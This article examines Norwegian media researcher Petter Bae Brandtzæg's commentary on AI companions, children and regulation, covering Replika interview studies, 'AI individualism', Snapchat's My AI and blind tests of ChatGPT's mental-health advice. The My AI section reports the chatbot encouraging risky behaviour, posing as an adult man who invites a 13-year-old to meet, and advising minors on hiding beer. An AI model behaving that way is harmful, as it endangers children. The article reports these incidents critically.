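# Petter Bae Brandtzæg's public commentary on AI companions, young people and regulation

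## Who Brandtzæg is and how he came to comment on AI companions

Petter Bae Brandtzæg (Brandtzaeg in his English-language publications) is a Norwegian media researcher who studies how people use chatbots and form relationships with them. He is professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo and chief scientist at SINTEF Digital, part of the research institute SINTEF. Since 2023 he has also commented on AI companions in op-eds and interviews in Norway and abroad. AI companions are chatbots that a company designs, or a user treats, as a friend, partner or confidant.

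According to his University of Oslo profile, Brandtzæg took a master's degree in psychology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in 2000 and a doctorate in media and communication at Oslo in 2012. The profile also lists him as a deputy member of Norway's privacy appeals board, Personvernnemnda, from 2017 to 2025, and the board's annual report, *Årsmelding 2024* (2025), lists him as personal deputy to Hans Marius Tessem, an engineer. The board hears appeals against decisions of the Norwegian Data Protection Authority. The King appoints its seven members for four years and may reappoint them for four more, and each member has a deputy. In 2024 the board dealt with appeals from Meta Ireland and Facebook Norway against coercive fines. Brandtzæg later wrote critically about Meta, but his listing as a deputy is not evidence that he sat in those cases.

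Brandtzæg's work on chatbots began well before ChatGPT. In 2017, he and Asbjørn Følstad, a colleague at SINTEF, told designers in *Chatbots and the New World of HCI* (human-computer interaction) to expect a shift from scrolling, swiping and clicking to writing to systems in ordinary language. He later studied friendship with chatbots alongside Marita Skjuve, a SINTEF researcher who was then a doctoral fellow at the University of Oslo. Their work centred on one app, Replika, whose founder, Eugenia Kuyda, told Ceurstemont (2023) that its mission was "to create an empathetic friend".

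Brandtzæg says irritation with an official report led him to widen his subject from friendship to society. In a late 2025 interview in Science Norway's *Researcher*, headlined "AI weakens our judgement", he said that the Norwegian Commission for Freedom of Expression had paid too little attention to AI in its 2022 report. ChatGPT came out a few months after the report. From February 2023 to December 2024 he led a project called "An AI-Powered Society", funded by the Norwegian Media Authority. The University of Oslo lists advice on "regulation of AI-generated content" among the project's aims, so regulation was part of his brief from the start of his public commentary.

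### The Replika interviews

Skjuve's early interviews were with people who had a close relationship with Replika. SINTEF reported her conclusion that such relationships give users value and meaning and can even be romantic. One user told her, "Without Replika, I would never have made it through."

Brandtzæg was first author of a similarly small study, *My AI Friend* (Brandtzaeg, Skjuve and Følstad, 2022), based on in-depth interviews with 19 people who had a friendship with the chatbot Replika. *My AI Friend* examined how they understood that friendship and whether friendship with a machine might change the idea of friendship itself. Speaking about his group's research the following year, Brandtzæg said that users valued being able to reach the chatbot at any time of day, which made the friendship easy to maintain. They also felt that it did not judge them, and confided in it much as they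 would in a diary. However, Replika sometimes lost track of a conversation or forgot earlier ones.

Interviews like these are good for learning what a relationship means to the person in it, but they can't show how common such relationships are or whether they make users less lonely. Everyone in the sample already had an AI friend, which excluded people who had tried Replika, disliked it and deleted it, and there was no comparison group.

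The studies are also dated. The interviews in *My AI Friend* took place before ChatGPT, when chatbots were much worse at conversation, and the forgetfulness users tolerated then is no basis for judging the products of 2026.

Skjuve has since become a public voice herself. In September 2026, the University of Oslo's communication staff described her work in Forskning.no's *For noen blir KI en bestevenn eller kjæreste. Forskere advarer* (2026) ("For some, AI becomes a best friend or partner. Researchers warn"). She had interviewed 50 people who had close relationships with Replika. She was most surprised by how real it felt to them, as they talked about the chatbot as if it were human. She concludes that the relationships and feelings are real, and that the only difference is that the other party isn't human. Since she also worked on the 2022 study of the same app, it would be unwise to treat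 her 50 interviews and that study's 19 as separate evidence.

The article also firmly advises that children and young people in particular should stay well away from services made for close relationships, because vulnerable people in a formative period can be strongly affected. This advice appears in a picture caption, not in a quotation from Skjuve, and the interviews alone don't fully support it. Fifty accounts of deep attachment show that these products can have a strong hold on someone, but finding out how often that harms a child would take a different kind of study. The advice still seems reasonable under uncertainty, given the possible harm to a child and how little the child would probably lose by waiting.

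Brandtzæg describes the relationship more coolly than Skjuve does. In the Science Norway interview he spoke of "pseudo-dialogue" and said that people believe they are in a conversation when the communication is one-way. He was talking about how ChatGPT and similar systems influence what people believe, not replying directly to her. The two positions are compatible, since a person's feelings can be real even if nobody returns them.

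### From networked individualism to AI individualism

By 2025 Brandtzæg's group had moved from studying individual users to studying the social structure around them, and needed terms for it. The September 2026 Forskning.no article defines "social AI", the broader term, as AI that is designed to communicate with people in natural language and can respond to social signals and take a social role, such as conversation partner or friend. Brandtzæg's examples range from Replika to ChatGPT and Claude. "AI companion" is a narrower term, but it also covers a general assistant once someone starts confiding in it.

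The term "social AI" covers both Replika, a product for people who want a relationship, and ChatGPT, which most people open to get something done. A finding about Replika users may not hold for ChatGPT users, so it is useful to check which product the evidence came from whenever Brandtzæg makes a claim about "social AI".

His main theoretical idea, AI individualism, builds on the sociologist Barry Wellman's "networked individualism". The argument goes in two steps.

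Before the internet, people got most of their support from strong ties (family, close friends and neighbours). Wellman argued that the internet made people less dependent on these ties. They could build their own, more scattered networks to suit themselves, and draw on them for support and for information that their family or neighbours didn't have. Much of the contact in these networks is with weak ties, such as acquaintances, former colleagues and friends of friends.

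*AI Individualism* (2025), the Oxford University Press chapter that introduced the concept, extends the argument to acquaintances. If a chatbot can supply information, practical help and some comfort, people need acquaintances less too. Networked individualism made strong ties less important, and AI individualism may do the same to weak ones. People gain control over when help comes and in what form, but they lose reciprocity. A colleague who explains a contract to someone can expect a favour in return, and the two get to know each other a little better. Someone who asks a chatbot instead owes no favour and forms no tie with another person.

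This is a prediction, suitably hedged ("may potentially reduce") and offered as a framework for later research. The group's earlier Replika interviews were about chatbots as friends and lovers, which are substitutes for strong ties, whereas the chapter's distinctive claim concerns acquaintances. We can learn very little from nineteen or fifty people devoted to Replika about whether office workers have stopped asking each other for advice. To support the weak-tie claim, a study would have to follow the same people over time and find that, as they asked chatbots more, they asked acquaintances less and then lost touch with them. Showing that many people ask chatbots things is not enough, since they may be asking more questions than before.

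Policy advisers have nonetheless adopted the term. The Norwegian Board of Technology uses it in *Artificial intimacy*, a project on how intimate technology affects individuals and society, and repeats the researchers' warning that personalised services may turn people into "super-individualists". The board lists possible benefits, such as less loneliness, alongside the risks of dependency, hidden influence and emotional manipulation. Brandtzæg's group also treats the outcome as open. Its short essay *AI Individualism* (2026), in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, is about a "hybrid" design approach that would combine human and AI relationships in socially responsible ways.

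### "Saved by AI" and the later warnings

In May 2024, a headline quoted Brandtzæg as saying "Many people who feel lonely are saved by AI". This may surprise readers who know him from his recent op-eds, and it raises the question of whether he has changed his mind.

The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute, a Swiss think tank, published two pieces with him. The longer is a November 2023 interview, *Can you be friends with Artificial Intelligence?* He said there that he had tried several AI companions over seven years out of professional curiosity, but had no AI friend in the personal sense. Asked about their advantages, he said they are always available, never tire, are more patient than any human, and simulate an empathy that feels real. When asked which groups he would recommend them to, he declined to be specific because "we know too little about the impact". He did suggest some possible uses,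 including companionship for lonely people and older adults, and an educational aid for children and teenagers.

Asked what people might lose, Brandtzæg said that relying too much on digital relationships could weaken social skills and reduce people's ability to connect deeply with others, with consequences for social cohesion.

The headline remark comes from Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute's *Petter Bae Brandtzaeg* (2024), a brief summary of a video interview. According to the summary, chatbots can help people with social phobias deal better with others, and some users rate an AI friendship as highly as a human one, or higher. It ends with his warning that AI that is too egocentric can endanger social capital, the resources people draw from their relationships.

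In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, an August 2026 essay against Meta's plans for personal agents, Brandtzaeg (2026) still granted that an always-available agent "can be a lifeline" for people who are isolated, overworked or geographically stranded. He has thus publicly held both views throughout. The difference in tone is probably partly due to the occasion, since in the interview he was asked about the advantages of AI friends, while in the essay he was arguing against Mark Zuckerberg.

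Some of his views did change, though. In 2023 he recommended a personal remedy, saying that "Balance and thoughtful integration are key." By late 2025 he was telling Science Norway that the technology was so intrusive that regulation was necessary, and that people could largely avoid social media but not AI. He was now describing something built into everyone's email and word processor, rather than an app that a lonely person chooses to download. His praise also became more cautious, going from "Many are saved" to "can be a lifeline." His interviews can support only the weaker claim. A user who says she would not have made it through without Replika may be right, but neither she nor the interviewer can know what would have happened otherwise.

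In 2026, Brandtzæg reconciled the benefits and harms of AI companions by saying that what helps an individual may not sustain a society. He doesn't resolve the tension between this view and the Stanford research he cites in the same passage, in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots reported lower well-being. These are much the same people for whom the agent was supposed to be a lifeline. If chatbots made them worse off, the benefit he grants is doubtful even for individuals. But it could also be that people who already felt worse were the ones who turned to chatbots, in which case the finding is little evidence of harm. The correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can the link he cites between heavy chatbot use and loneliness. From his record, he seems to treat the lifeline as the exception and the harm as the trend,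 which is a defensible guess that hasn't yet been established.

### His commentary by date

The table lists his main interviews and essays in order. Three of the dated entries are based on SINTEF's publication records: his interview in Ceurstemont's article *Buddying Up to AI* (Communications of the ACM, 2023); the interview *AI as Your BFF?* (2023), whose record lists no outlet; and the March 2026 essay *AI Individualism*. SINTEF's list of his work also includes two Norwegian titles without a date, outlet or text. The table marks entries for which only a title is available, since a title doesn't reliably show what he argued.

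| Date | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Interview, Communications of the ACM | Friendship and chatbot companions |
| 8 October 2023 | Interview, *AI as Your BFF?* | Title only |
| 30 November 2023 | Interview, Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute | Benefits and limits of AI friends |
| 21 May 2024 | Video interview, Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute | Loneliness; risk to social capital |
| Late 2025 | Interview, Science Norway | AI individualism, judgement, regulation |
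| 31 March 2026 | Essay, *AI Individualism* | Hybrid social design; one-line abstract only |
| 12 August 2026 | Essay, Brandtzaeg | Meta's plan for personal agents |
| Undated | "Aldersgrensen som glemte chatboten" ("The age limit that forgot the chatbot") | Title only |
| Undated | "Hvem skal vi frykte – KI eller dommedagsprofetene?" ("Whom should we fear: AI or the prophets of doom?") | Title only |

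Skjuve's public work is easy to confuse with Brandtzæg's because they work in the same research group and have written several papers together. SINTEF lists hers separately, including "Må kjæresten din være et menneske?" ("Does your partner have to be a human being?") and a piece on the death of Sewell, a 14-year-old whose suicide some blamed on an AI chat service.

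## Snapchat's My AI and his warnings about children

In 2023, Snap added a chatbot called My AI to the contact lists of users of its messaging app, Snapchat. Unlike Replika's users, these people, many of them children, had not sought out an artificial friend. That makes My AI a useful case for testing Brandtzæg's warnings about social AI.

### What My AI is

Snap released My AI to paying Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all users on 19 April, according to *Other decisions* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The chatbot runs on OpenAI's GPT technology, with safeguards added by Snap. *ChatGPT now also on Snapchat*, a guide on Better Internet for Kids, an EU website about children's online safety, describes it as a stripped-down ChatGPT that writes shorter texts and poses as a friend. Users can name it, change its avatar,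 add it to group chats and send it photos. At launch it sat at the top of the friends list even if the user never wrote to it, and only Snapchat+ subscribers and people who found a workaround could remove it.

Many users resented this. DataEthics' *Friend or Foe* reports that Snapchat's average rating in the US App Store was 3.05 in the first quarter of 2023 and dropped to 1.67 within a week at the end of April. Users often complained that My AI appeared as their most important contact and that they couldn't delete or move it. But app reviews come from people annoyed enough to write one, so the drop is poor evidence of how many teenagers started chatting with My AI without complaint.

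My AI is social AI in Brandtzæg's sense, but whether it counts as an AI companion depends partly on the user. Common Sense Media's assessment, *My AI*, objected that the chatbot introduces itself as a virtual friend who is there to chat, inform and support, and that its profile looks like any other user's. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025), a paper on adolescents' use of My AI and their emotional reactions to it, describes the chatbot as designed specifically for young people's social and support needs. But Better Internet for Kids expected pupils to use it for homework and quick facts as well. A child can start with homework and end up confiding in the same chat without having decided to get an AI friend.

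Snap later let parents limit a teenager's access through Family Center, its parental control tool. It also added repeated warnings that answers may be wrong or harmful, and a "time-out" for users who abuse the chatbot. Common Sense Media welcomed the parental limits but objected that My AI stayed on for every teenager whose parents hadn't restricted it, and that opting out still required a paid subscription.

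### What Brandtzæg has warned about

My AI hardly appears in Brandtzæg's traceable commentary. It comes up in the Science Norway interview only because a school pupil had praised it alongside ChatGPT, and none of the titles in SINTEF's list of his recent media appearances mentions it. He has given two warnings about social AI in general that are relevant to My AI, one about dependence and one about influence, but neither is specifically about children.

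In *Utsatt for å bli avhengige og manipulerte* ("At risk of becoming dependent and manipulated"), Skjønberg (2026) complained that Norway's new screen advice warns about TikTok and Snapchat but not about children using AI chatbots as friends. He argued that an endlessly supportive, patient and agreeable chatbot is a bad model for real relationships. My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat, so the advice covers it only indirectly. A parent who follows the advice on Snapchat may deal with My AI by accident, or may approve the app for messages to grandparents and never notice the chatbot.

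### Dependence

Brandtzæg starts his explanation of dependence with convenience. Chatbots answer at any hour, adapt to what the user likes and "rarely make demands of their own", as he put it in August 2026. Other people make demands, and getting on with them takes negotiation and compromise. In 2023 he also told the Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute that he worried about weaker social skills. Together the two pieces suggest a loop, though neither describes all of it. Users who find chatbots easier company get less practice with people, then find people harder to get on with, which makes the chatbot even more attractive.

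The loop is more worrying for children in one respect, because a ten-year-old hasn't yet acquired the social skills that an adult might lose. But chatbots could also help children develop those skills. The Gottlieb Duttweiler Institute reported from its 2024 interview with Brandtzæg that chatbots can help people with social phobias. If so, a shy teenager might well rehearse a difficult conversation with My AI before having it with a friend.

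My AI has the features that start the loop. Common Sense Media found it "always available, encouraging, and quick to agree". It is unclear whether those features have the effect he fears. His evidence is two correlations in his August 2026 essay: the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, and the Stanford result on isolated people who seek support from chatbots.

Brandtzæg words his claim about heavy use carefully ("has been associated with"). He is less careful about the Stanford research, saying it suggests that chatbots "may worsen loneliness among vulnerable users", which is a causal claim. He also applies both findings to chatbot users in general, so they don't directly show how a 12-year-old on Snapchat would be affected.

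*Titkos pszichológus a zsebben* ("A secret psychologist in your pocket"; Horváth, 2026) summarises a Canadian survey of nearly 40,000 pupils in grades 4 to 12, a group closer to the children in question. More than a fifth of the pupils had asked AI for emotional support or advice. They were twice as likely as other pupils to have emotional difficulties at a clinical level. The gap narrowed when the researchers accounted for loneliness and other background factors, but it didn't disappear.

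The researchers suspect that the children who turn to chatbots were already struggling. That seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap, since a child in difficulty has a reason to look for help wherever it is available. Chatbots could still do harm, because a struggling child could get worse after turning to one.

Whichever way the causation runs, the Canadian numbers imply that a large share of the children who most need a good answer are talking to chatbots. If a fifth of pupils are twice as likely as the rest to have serious emotional difficulties, that fifth includes about a third of all pupils with such difficulties. Brandtzæg has a plausible mechanism and a worrying correlation to support his claim about dependence, but the causal claim is still unproven for children. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign access to a chatbot, or at least follow the same children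 from before they started using one.

### Influence and harmful answers

Brandtzæg's second warning is about influence, which is manipulation only in a loose sense. He explains it with "model power", a concept from the Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten. Model power is the influence that comes from supplying a picture of reality to people who accept it because they have none of their own. In the 1970s, Bråten was thinking of the media, science and other authorities. Brandtzæg argues that AI systems now hold this power and could end up with "model monopolies".

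Brandtzæg told Science Norway that users meet a system that appears to have read everything, and they mistake what he calls pseudo-dialogue for cooperation. He said studies he and his colleagues reviewed suggest that users then follow its advice, even if they think of themselves as critical. He also said that a few American companies with commercial aims are behind the system.

This account applies well to children, because model power depends on the other party having no competing view of the world, and a nine-year-old has fewer such views than an adult, for instance on sex or alcohol. But influence becomes manipulation only when somebody uses it for their own ends. Snap has a possible motive, since it uses chats with My AI to personalise content and advertising. Neither Better Internet for Kids nor Common Sense Media reports a case in which the chatbot steered a child towards a purchase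 or an opinion for Snap's benefit.

The OECD's *Snapchat's My AI Chatbot Gives Harmful Advice to Minors* reports that the Center for Humane Technology, a US campaign group, tested My AI in 2023 and found that it encouraged risky behaviour and failed to recognise predatory situations. In *A chatbot that can advise teenagers how to hide pot*, published in the Irish Times in May of that year, the columnist Breda O'Brien (2023) accused Snap's founders of using teenagers as guinea pigs to raise advertising revenue.

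The OECD's *Snapchat AI Chatbot Poses as Adult, Suggests Meeting 13-Year-Old Girl* (2023) describes a more alarming case from September 2023. My AI posed as a 25-year-old man and suggested that a 13-year-old girl meet him in a local park, telling her that "age is just a number". Both OECD entries are machine-written summaries in a database of AI incidents, so they are weaker evidence than the original tests or reports would be. The man did not exist, so the danger was that a child might learn to treat such an invitation as normal.

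These answers came from 2023 models, and OpenAI's models have changed a great deal since. But Snap's early fixes didn't solve the problem. After Snap added parental controls, Common Sense Media went back to My AI with accounts set up to look like those of minors, and again easily got advice on sexual intimacy and on where to hide beer. Many of My AI's answers also repeated stereotypes about women and older people without triggering the safeguards.

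Failures like these have little to do with commercial steering, because Snap earns nothing from a chatbot that tells a child where to hide beer and loses a good deal when a newspaper reports it. But they make model power matter more, since bad advice harms only those who follow it. The tests with dummy accounts recorded what My AI would tell a child. Finding out how many children acted on its advice would take a different kind of study.

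### Privacy and the regulators

Brandtzæg considered it one of the attractions of an AI friend that users could confide in it as they would in a diary, as Replika users did. The privacy objections to My AI came from child-safety organisations and regulators.

Better Internet for Kids warned that Snap stored everything users sent to My AI, along with their location unless they had turned location sharing off. Users could delete messages only one at a time, which made it impractical to clear a long history. Common Sense Media was also concerned about photos and voice notes, because a voice recording identifies the speaker and cannot be effectively anonymised.

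In June 2023, the ICO opened an investigation concerning two duties in UK data protection law, which Boardman explains in *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*. Under Article 35, a company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what it will do with people's data and what could go wrong. Under Article 36, it must consult the regulator if the assessment shows high risks that the company hasn't reduced.

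On 6 October 2023 the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. In the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), Commissioner John Edwards spoke of "a worrying failure" to assess the privacy risks to children and other users before My AI's launch. The ICO asked readers not to conclude from the notice that Snap had broken the law.

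According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Snap had asked to meet the ICO in April 2023, and its assessment had already gone through four versions by the time the regulator formally requested copies. The dispute was about whether the assessment was good enough. Snap revised it again during the investigation, and the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), dated 21 May 2024, found that Snap had not infringed either article.

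According to CAIDP's *UK Privacy Watchdog Clears Snap's AI Chatbot After Review*, the ICO found that Snap had an assessment that met Article 35 "as of 22 November 2023". By then, My AI had been available to every user, including 13-year-olds, for seven months. When it closed the case, the ICO told other companies to deal with the data protection risks of generative AI before bringing products to market (*We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks*, 2024). Snap was cleared of an infringement, but the case is a poor example of checking for risks before launch. The decision also has no bearing on the chatbot's harmful answers, because Articles 35 and 36 concern the handling of personal data.

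In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced on 16 January 2025 that it had referred a complaint about My AI to the Department of Justice. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) concerns "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The investigation began with a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025), the FTC must refer a case to the department when a company has violated a settlement or when the agency wants civil penalties. Bloomberg Law described the matter as a potential lawsuit over children's privacy.

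Three commissioners voted to publish the statement, and the FTC recorded the other two as absent. Andrew Ferguson, one of the absent commissioners, objected publicly in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025). He called the closed meeting "farcical" and pointed out that the FTC doesn't normally disclose a referral before somebody files the complaint in court. Snap's spokesperson, Monique Bellamy, replied that the complaint was "based on inaccuracies, and lacks concrete evidence", according to *The FTC is referring a complaint over Snap's AI chatbot*, Techyes' copy of a news item.

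The complaint was not public, as the Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) noted, so outsiders could not check the allegation or Snap's denial. The referral shows that three commissioners thought there was a case to bring, but it is not a finding that My AI harmed children. The FTC later widened its interest to the whole industry and, as Dataconomy reported, sent information orders to the owners of Snapchat, ChatGPT, Character.AI and several other services.

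### How many young people use companions

Around a third of young people have an AI companion, according to a survey of 16,000 people that Knudsen (2026), in *Studie*, reported for the Norwegian technology site Digi.no in November 2026. The survey reached Norway through the American magazine Wired, and the result can't be taken as a Norwegian figure. The share also depends on what the survey counted as a companion.

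The firmer numbers for Norway are about access. *«Alle andre får lov»* ("Everyone else is allowed"), a report for the Norwegian Media Authority (Frøytlog, 2025), cites a 2024 survey in which 45% of children aged 9 to 12 were allowed to use Snapchat, which has an age limit of 13. Another 2% used it without permission. In May 2025, the report still listed My AI as available to everyone on the app. Close to half of Norwegian children in that age group therefore had access to a chatbot they were officially too young for, though these figures don't show how many of them talked to it.

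Interviews with ten families for the same report suggest that parental controls are a weak safeguard. Some parents chose Snapchat because they thought it was easier to control than Facebook or Instagram, and some couldn't remember which settings they had used. One mother found out that her 11-year-old had given 1973 as his year of birth, so any protection based on stated age would apply to him as if he were about fifty.

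Parents may not hear about the conversations either. In an American survey that Horváth also describes, about a fifth of 12- to 21-year-olds had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two thirds of those had told nobody.

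## Young people who ask chatbots for mental health advice

In his public comments on young people who confide in chatbots, Brandtzæg relies mainly on two Norwegian studies. One was a questionnaire given to 166 high school students. The other was a blind test that compared a chatbot's answers to mental health questions with professionals' answers. Both come up in Jaere's *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, the University of Oslo's November 2025 interview with him. Science Norway ran the interview as "AI weakens our judgement".

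### What 166 students wrote

Brandtzæg's group published the questionnaire study as *Emerging AI individualism* (2025). The number of students, the school level and the open-ended questions match the description in the interview.

One of the two students quoted in the interview liked ChatGPT and My AI because they go "straight to the point", which saved searching through books and websites. The other opened up to ChatGPT about difficult things and got comfort and good advice. They were not typical, because most of the 166 students did not yet use such services regularly. Those who did said they got personalised help, emotional support, entertainment and creative ideas, and the researchers saw signs that chatbots were becoming part of personal decisions. The students also named risks, including misinformation, loss of privacy and emotional overdependence.

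As with the Replika interviews, the answers can't show how common each use is, since a student who doesn't mention comfort may still go to a chatbot for it. The group interprets the answers as an emerging shift towards AI individualism, but the students filled in the questionnaire only once, so it can't show a shift.

### The blind test

According to the interview, more than half of the participants preferred the chatbot's answers, under 20% preferred the professional's, and 30% said both. Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026), in *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, give the exact figures as 52%, 19% and 29%, from 123 students aged 16 to 20. The group had already reported on these students in a Norwegian journal in 2025, and Science Norway's *Young people prefer AI when they have questions about mental health* describes that earlier paper. Because both papers cover the same students,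 they do not confirm the finding independently.

The 123 students, 98 of them female, came from six high schools and took part in class in autumn 2023. The questions came from ung.no, a Norwegian government service where people aged 13 to 20 can anonymously ask psychologists, doctors, social workers and other professionals for advice. The researchers picked 36 of 324 questions. In May 2023 they gave each one to GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT, with no further instructions, and cleared the history between questions. They then cut phrases that would reveal who had written an answer, such as a greeting from ung.no or ChatGPT's reminder that it was an AI and couldn't make a diagnosis.

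Each student in the test read two questions that other young people had sent to ung.no, each with two unsigned answers. The students rated every answer from 1 to 7 on four points: whether it acknowledged the asker's feelings, dealt with the problem, was easy to understand and gave useful guidance. For each question, they then recommended one answer or both and explained why. One student, participant 83, praised an answer written by ChatGPT because it suggested solutions and ways to improve everyday life if the situation came up again. The researchers have posted examples of the questions and answers on the Open Science Framework, a public repository.

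The "both" group in the interview includes students who found the answers equally good and students who preferred ChatGPT's answer to one question and the professional's to the other.

These students seem to have preferred ChatGPT because it told the asker what to do, not because it seemed kinder. In their comments, 43% praised ChatGPT's answers for concrete, actionable advice, while only 5% praised the professionals' answers for it. Similar shares mentioned a compassionate tone in ChatGPT's answers (9%) and the professionals' (11%).

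Norwegian rules may partly explain that advantage, because professionals at ung.no can give advice but not individual healthcare, while ChatGPT had no such restriction. Removing ChatGPT's disclaimers was necessary to keep the test blind, but real users would have seen those cautions.

The researchers left out questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse. Leaving them out was reasonable in a classroom, but it limits the result to questions where bad advice would probably do the least harm. Young and colleagues (2024), whose study Skjuve and colleagues cite, found that young people preferred an adult mentor's advice on suicidal thoughts and were more open to AI on less sensitive subjects.

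Above all, nobody checked whether the answers were correct, and a clear, practical answer can still be wrong. The students rating the answers had not asked the questions, so they could say which answer they would recommend, but not whether following it would have made the person who wrote to ung.no feel better.

### What professionals thought, and what a label changed

The same paper includes ratings from 31 of the roughly 40 professionals who answer questions for ung.no. *AI aversion?* (Brandtzaeg and Skjuve, 2026) reports a second experiment, which used the same selection of questions with 440 Norwegians aged 17 to 21 in June 2024. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the answers with or without the author's identity. The table shows whose answers each group recommended.

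| Participants | ChatGPT | Professional | Both or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, author hidden | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| 31 professionals, author hidden | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| 224 young people, author hidden | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| 216 young people, author named | 24% | 46% | 31% |

The difference between young people and professionals in the first two rows was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that ChatGPT appealed more to young people. Equally, 31 people are too few to establish that professionals think the answers equally good. The professionals were also judging their own service, and some may have recognised its style or even an answer they had written.

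The professionals were more critical, with about 84% naming at least one problem with an answer, compared with 49% of the students. Nearly a quarter of the professionals found ChatGPT too factual, and four of the 31 objected to its talk of diagnoses. None pointed out a factual error, but SINTEF's *Mental health study* notes that nobody had asked them to look for any. Each professional also read only two ChatGPT answers, so each of the 36 answers had fewer than two readers on average. The lack of reported errors is a little reassuring about GPT-4 on mild questions, but it falls well short of a safety check.

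The experiment with 440 people matters more for Brandtzæg's conclusion. Even when the author was hidden, only 39% of participants recommended ChatGPT, and the three-way split was not statistically significant. ChatGPT scored higher on all four ratings. When participants knew who had written each answer, the professional overtook ChatGPT and was recommended by nearly half of them. The ratings changed less than the recommendations. The professionals now scored higher only on making the asker feel seen and heard.

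This undermines the lesson many readers would take from the interview, that young people would rather hear from a chatbot than from a professional, because outside an experiment they know when they are using ChatGPT. It doesn't contradict Brandtzæg himself, who said only that people sometimes prefer AI-generated content. His group had submitted the paper on naming the author in May 2025, six months before the interview, yet Jaere reports only the blind result. This doesn't prove that Brandtzæg withheld the other result, since an interviewee doesn't decide what a writer leaves out.

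Science Norway reports that Anne Holter Bentzrød, a senior health adviser at ung.no, took the effect of naming the author as a reason to keep giving young people answers from real people. However, both experiments presented the two answers at the same time. In practice, ChatGPT replies in seconds, while ung.no took about two days on average and has recently cut that to about one. A 17-year-old who would choose the professional's answer if shown both may still ask ChatGPT at midnight, and the experiments do not show how many would wait for ung.no.

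### Model power

Brandtzæg took the blind test as a sign of "how powerful this technology is", and he explains such power with Bråten's idea of model power. In *Model Monopoly and Communication*, Bråten (1973) criticised attempts to make organisations and societies more democratic merely by giving people more opportunities to communicate, because more communication doesn't by itself close a gap in influence.

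In an invented example, a company gives its workers seats on the board. Management arrives with forecasts, categories and a theory of what makes the business profitable, and the workers have nothing comparable. They can take part only by arguing in management's terms, which seem more natural with every meeting. The workers talk more than before but may have less of a view of their own. Management has a model monopoly as long as no rival account is available.

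Brandtzæg's group applied this to chatbots in *Understanding Model Power in Social AI* (2024), a review of recent user studies. A conversation with ChatGPT feels mutual, and users can adjust a chatbot to their taste, which *I wanted it to feel more personal* (Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) treats as an example of AI individualism. Brandtzæg's phrase "one-way communication" is wrong if taken literally, since the user's words shape every reply. It makes more sense if it means that a chat can change the user's idea of what anxiety is, for example, without changing the underlying model.

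In the blind test, some students took a thorough answer as a sign that its author cared, which suggests one way such influence could build up. That inference is sensible when the author is a person, who has to spend time writing a long reply, but a chatbot can produce one in almost no time. Skjuve and colleagues warn that this could lead to misplaced trust, and explicitly connect it to model power.

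Brandtzæg also worries that American information in models like ChatGPT will affect Norwegian values, norms and decisions. He estimates that as little as 0.1% of the material in these models is Norwegian. The interview gives no calculation for this figure, so it is best treated as a rough indication of scale. Norwegian students still found what GPT-4 wrote in Norwegian relevant and useful, but fluent Norwegian could also make foreign assumptions harder to notice. One professional in the blind test complained that a mention of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, was irrelevant to young people. This is only one comment, but it fits Brandtzæg's concern.

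### Whether people follow the advice

In the interview, Brandtzæg said that people who call themselves critical of AI still follow its advice, a claim based on studies his group had reviewed. He described this influence as something that already happens. The abstract of *Understanding Model Power in Social AI* is more cautious and says only that the models reflected in social AI "may disproportionately impact" its interactions with people, potentially leading to model monopolies.

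His group's experiments can't settle the matter, because participants said what they would recommend to somebody else and didn't have to act on anything themselves. The closest evidence Brandtzaeg and Skjuve cite is from Böhm and colleagues (2023), who found that people thought an AI author less competent when they knew it was an AI, but were no less willing to follow or share its advice. This fits "critical but following" quite well. Still, willingness on a questionnaire isn't behaviour, and the participants were about as willing to follow a human. If people follow advice from both at similar rates, the finding is about advice in general and doesn't show that AI has any special influence.

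Another difficulty with the claim is that following good advice isn't a failure of judgement. The worrying cases are those in which people follow bad advice they could have caught. In one case from the interview, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø used a report that relied on sources AI had made up as a basis for a proposal to close eight schools, although the people involved had every reason to check. This seems a better illustration of model power than the blind test, but one case can't show how often people make this mistake. The interview also cites a survey in which 91% of Norwegians were concerned about false information from AI services, but it doesn't cover what those people did with the answers they got.

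Participants viewed answers less favourably when ChatGPT was named as the author, and the words "health professional" had more influence. In the named condition, 24% of participants cited professional authorship as a point in an answer's favour. This suggests that ChatGPT lacks the authority over young Norwegians that Brandtzæg ascribes to "a kind of almighty entity", since such authority should have made answers bearing its name more appealing.

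The experiment is arguably a weak test of model power, because it put a rival answer right beside ChatGPT's, and Bråten's theory is about people who have no rival account. A teenager alone with a chatbot is much closer to that situation. *Chatten som fortrolig* ("The chat as confidant"), a Danish interview study by Kessing, Schmidt and Tønnesen (2026), suggests that many young people are not so alone. Those interviewed used ChatGPT as a supplement, and several would put professional help first for serious problems. Brandtzæg's claim is therefore plausible for young people with nobody else to ask, but much weaker as a statement about young people in general.

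### What AI literacy could achieve

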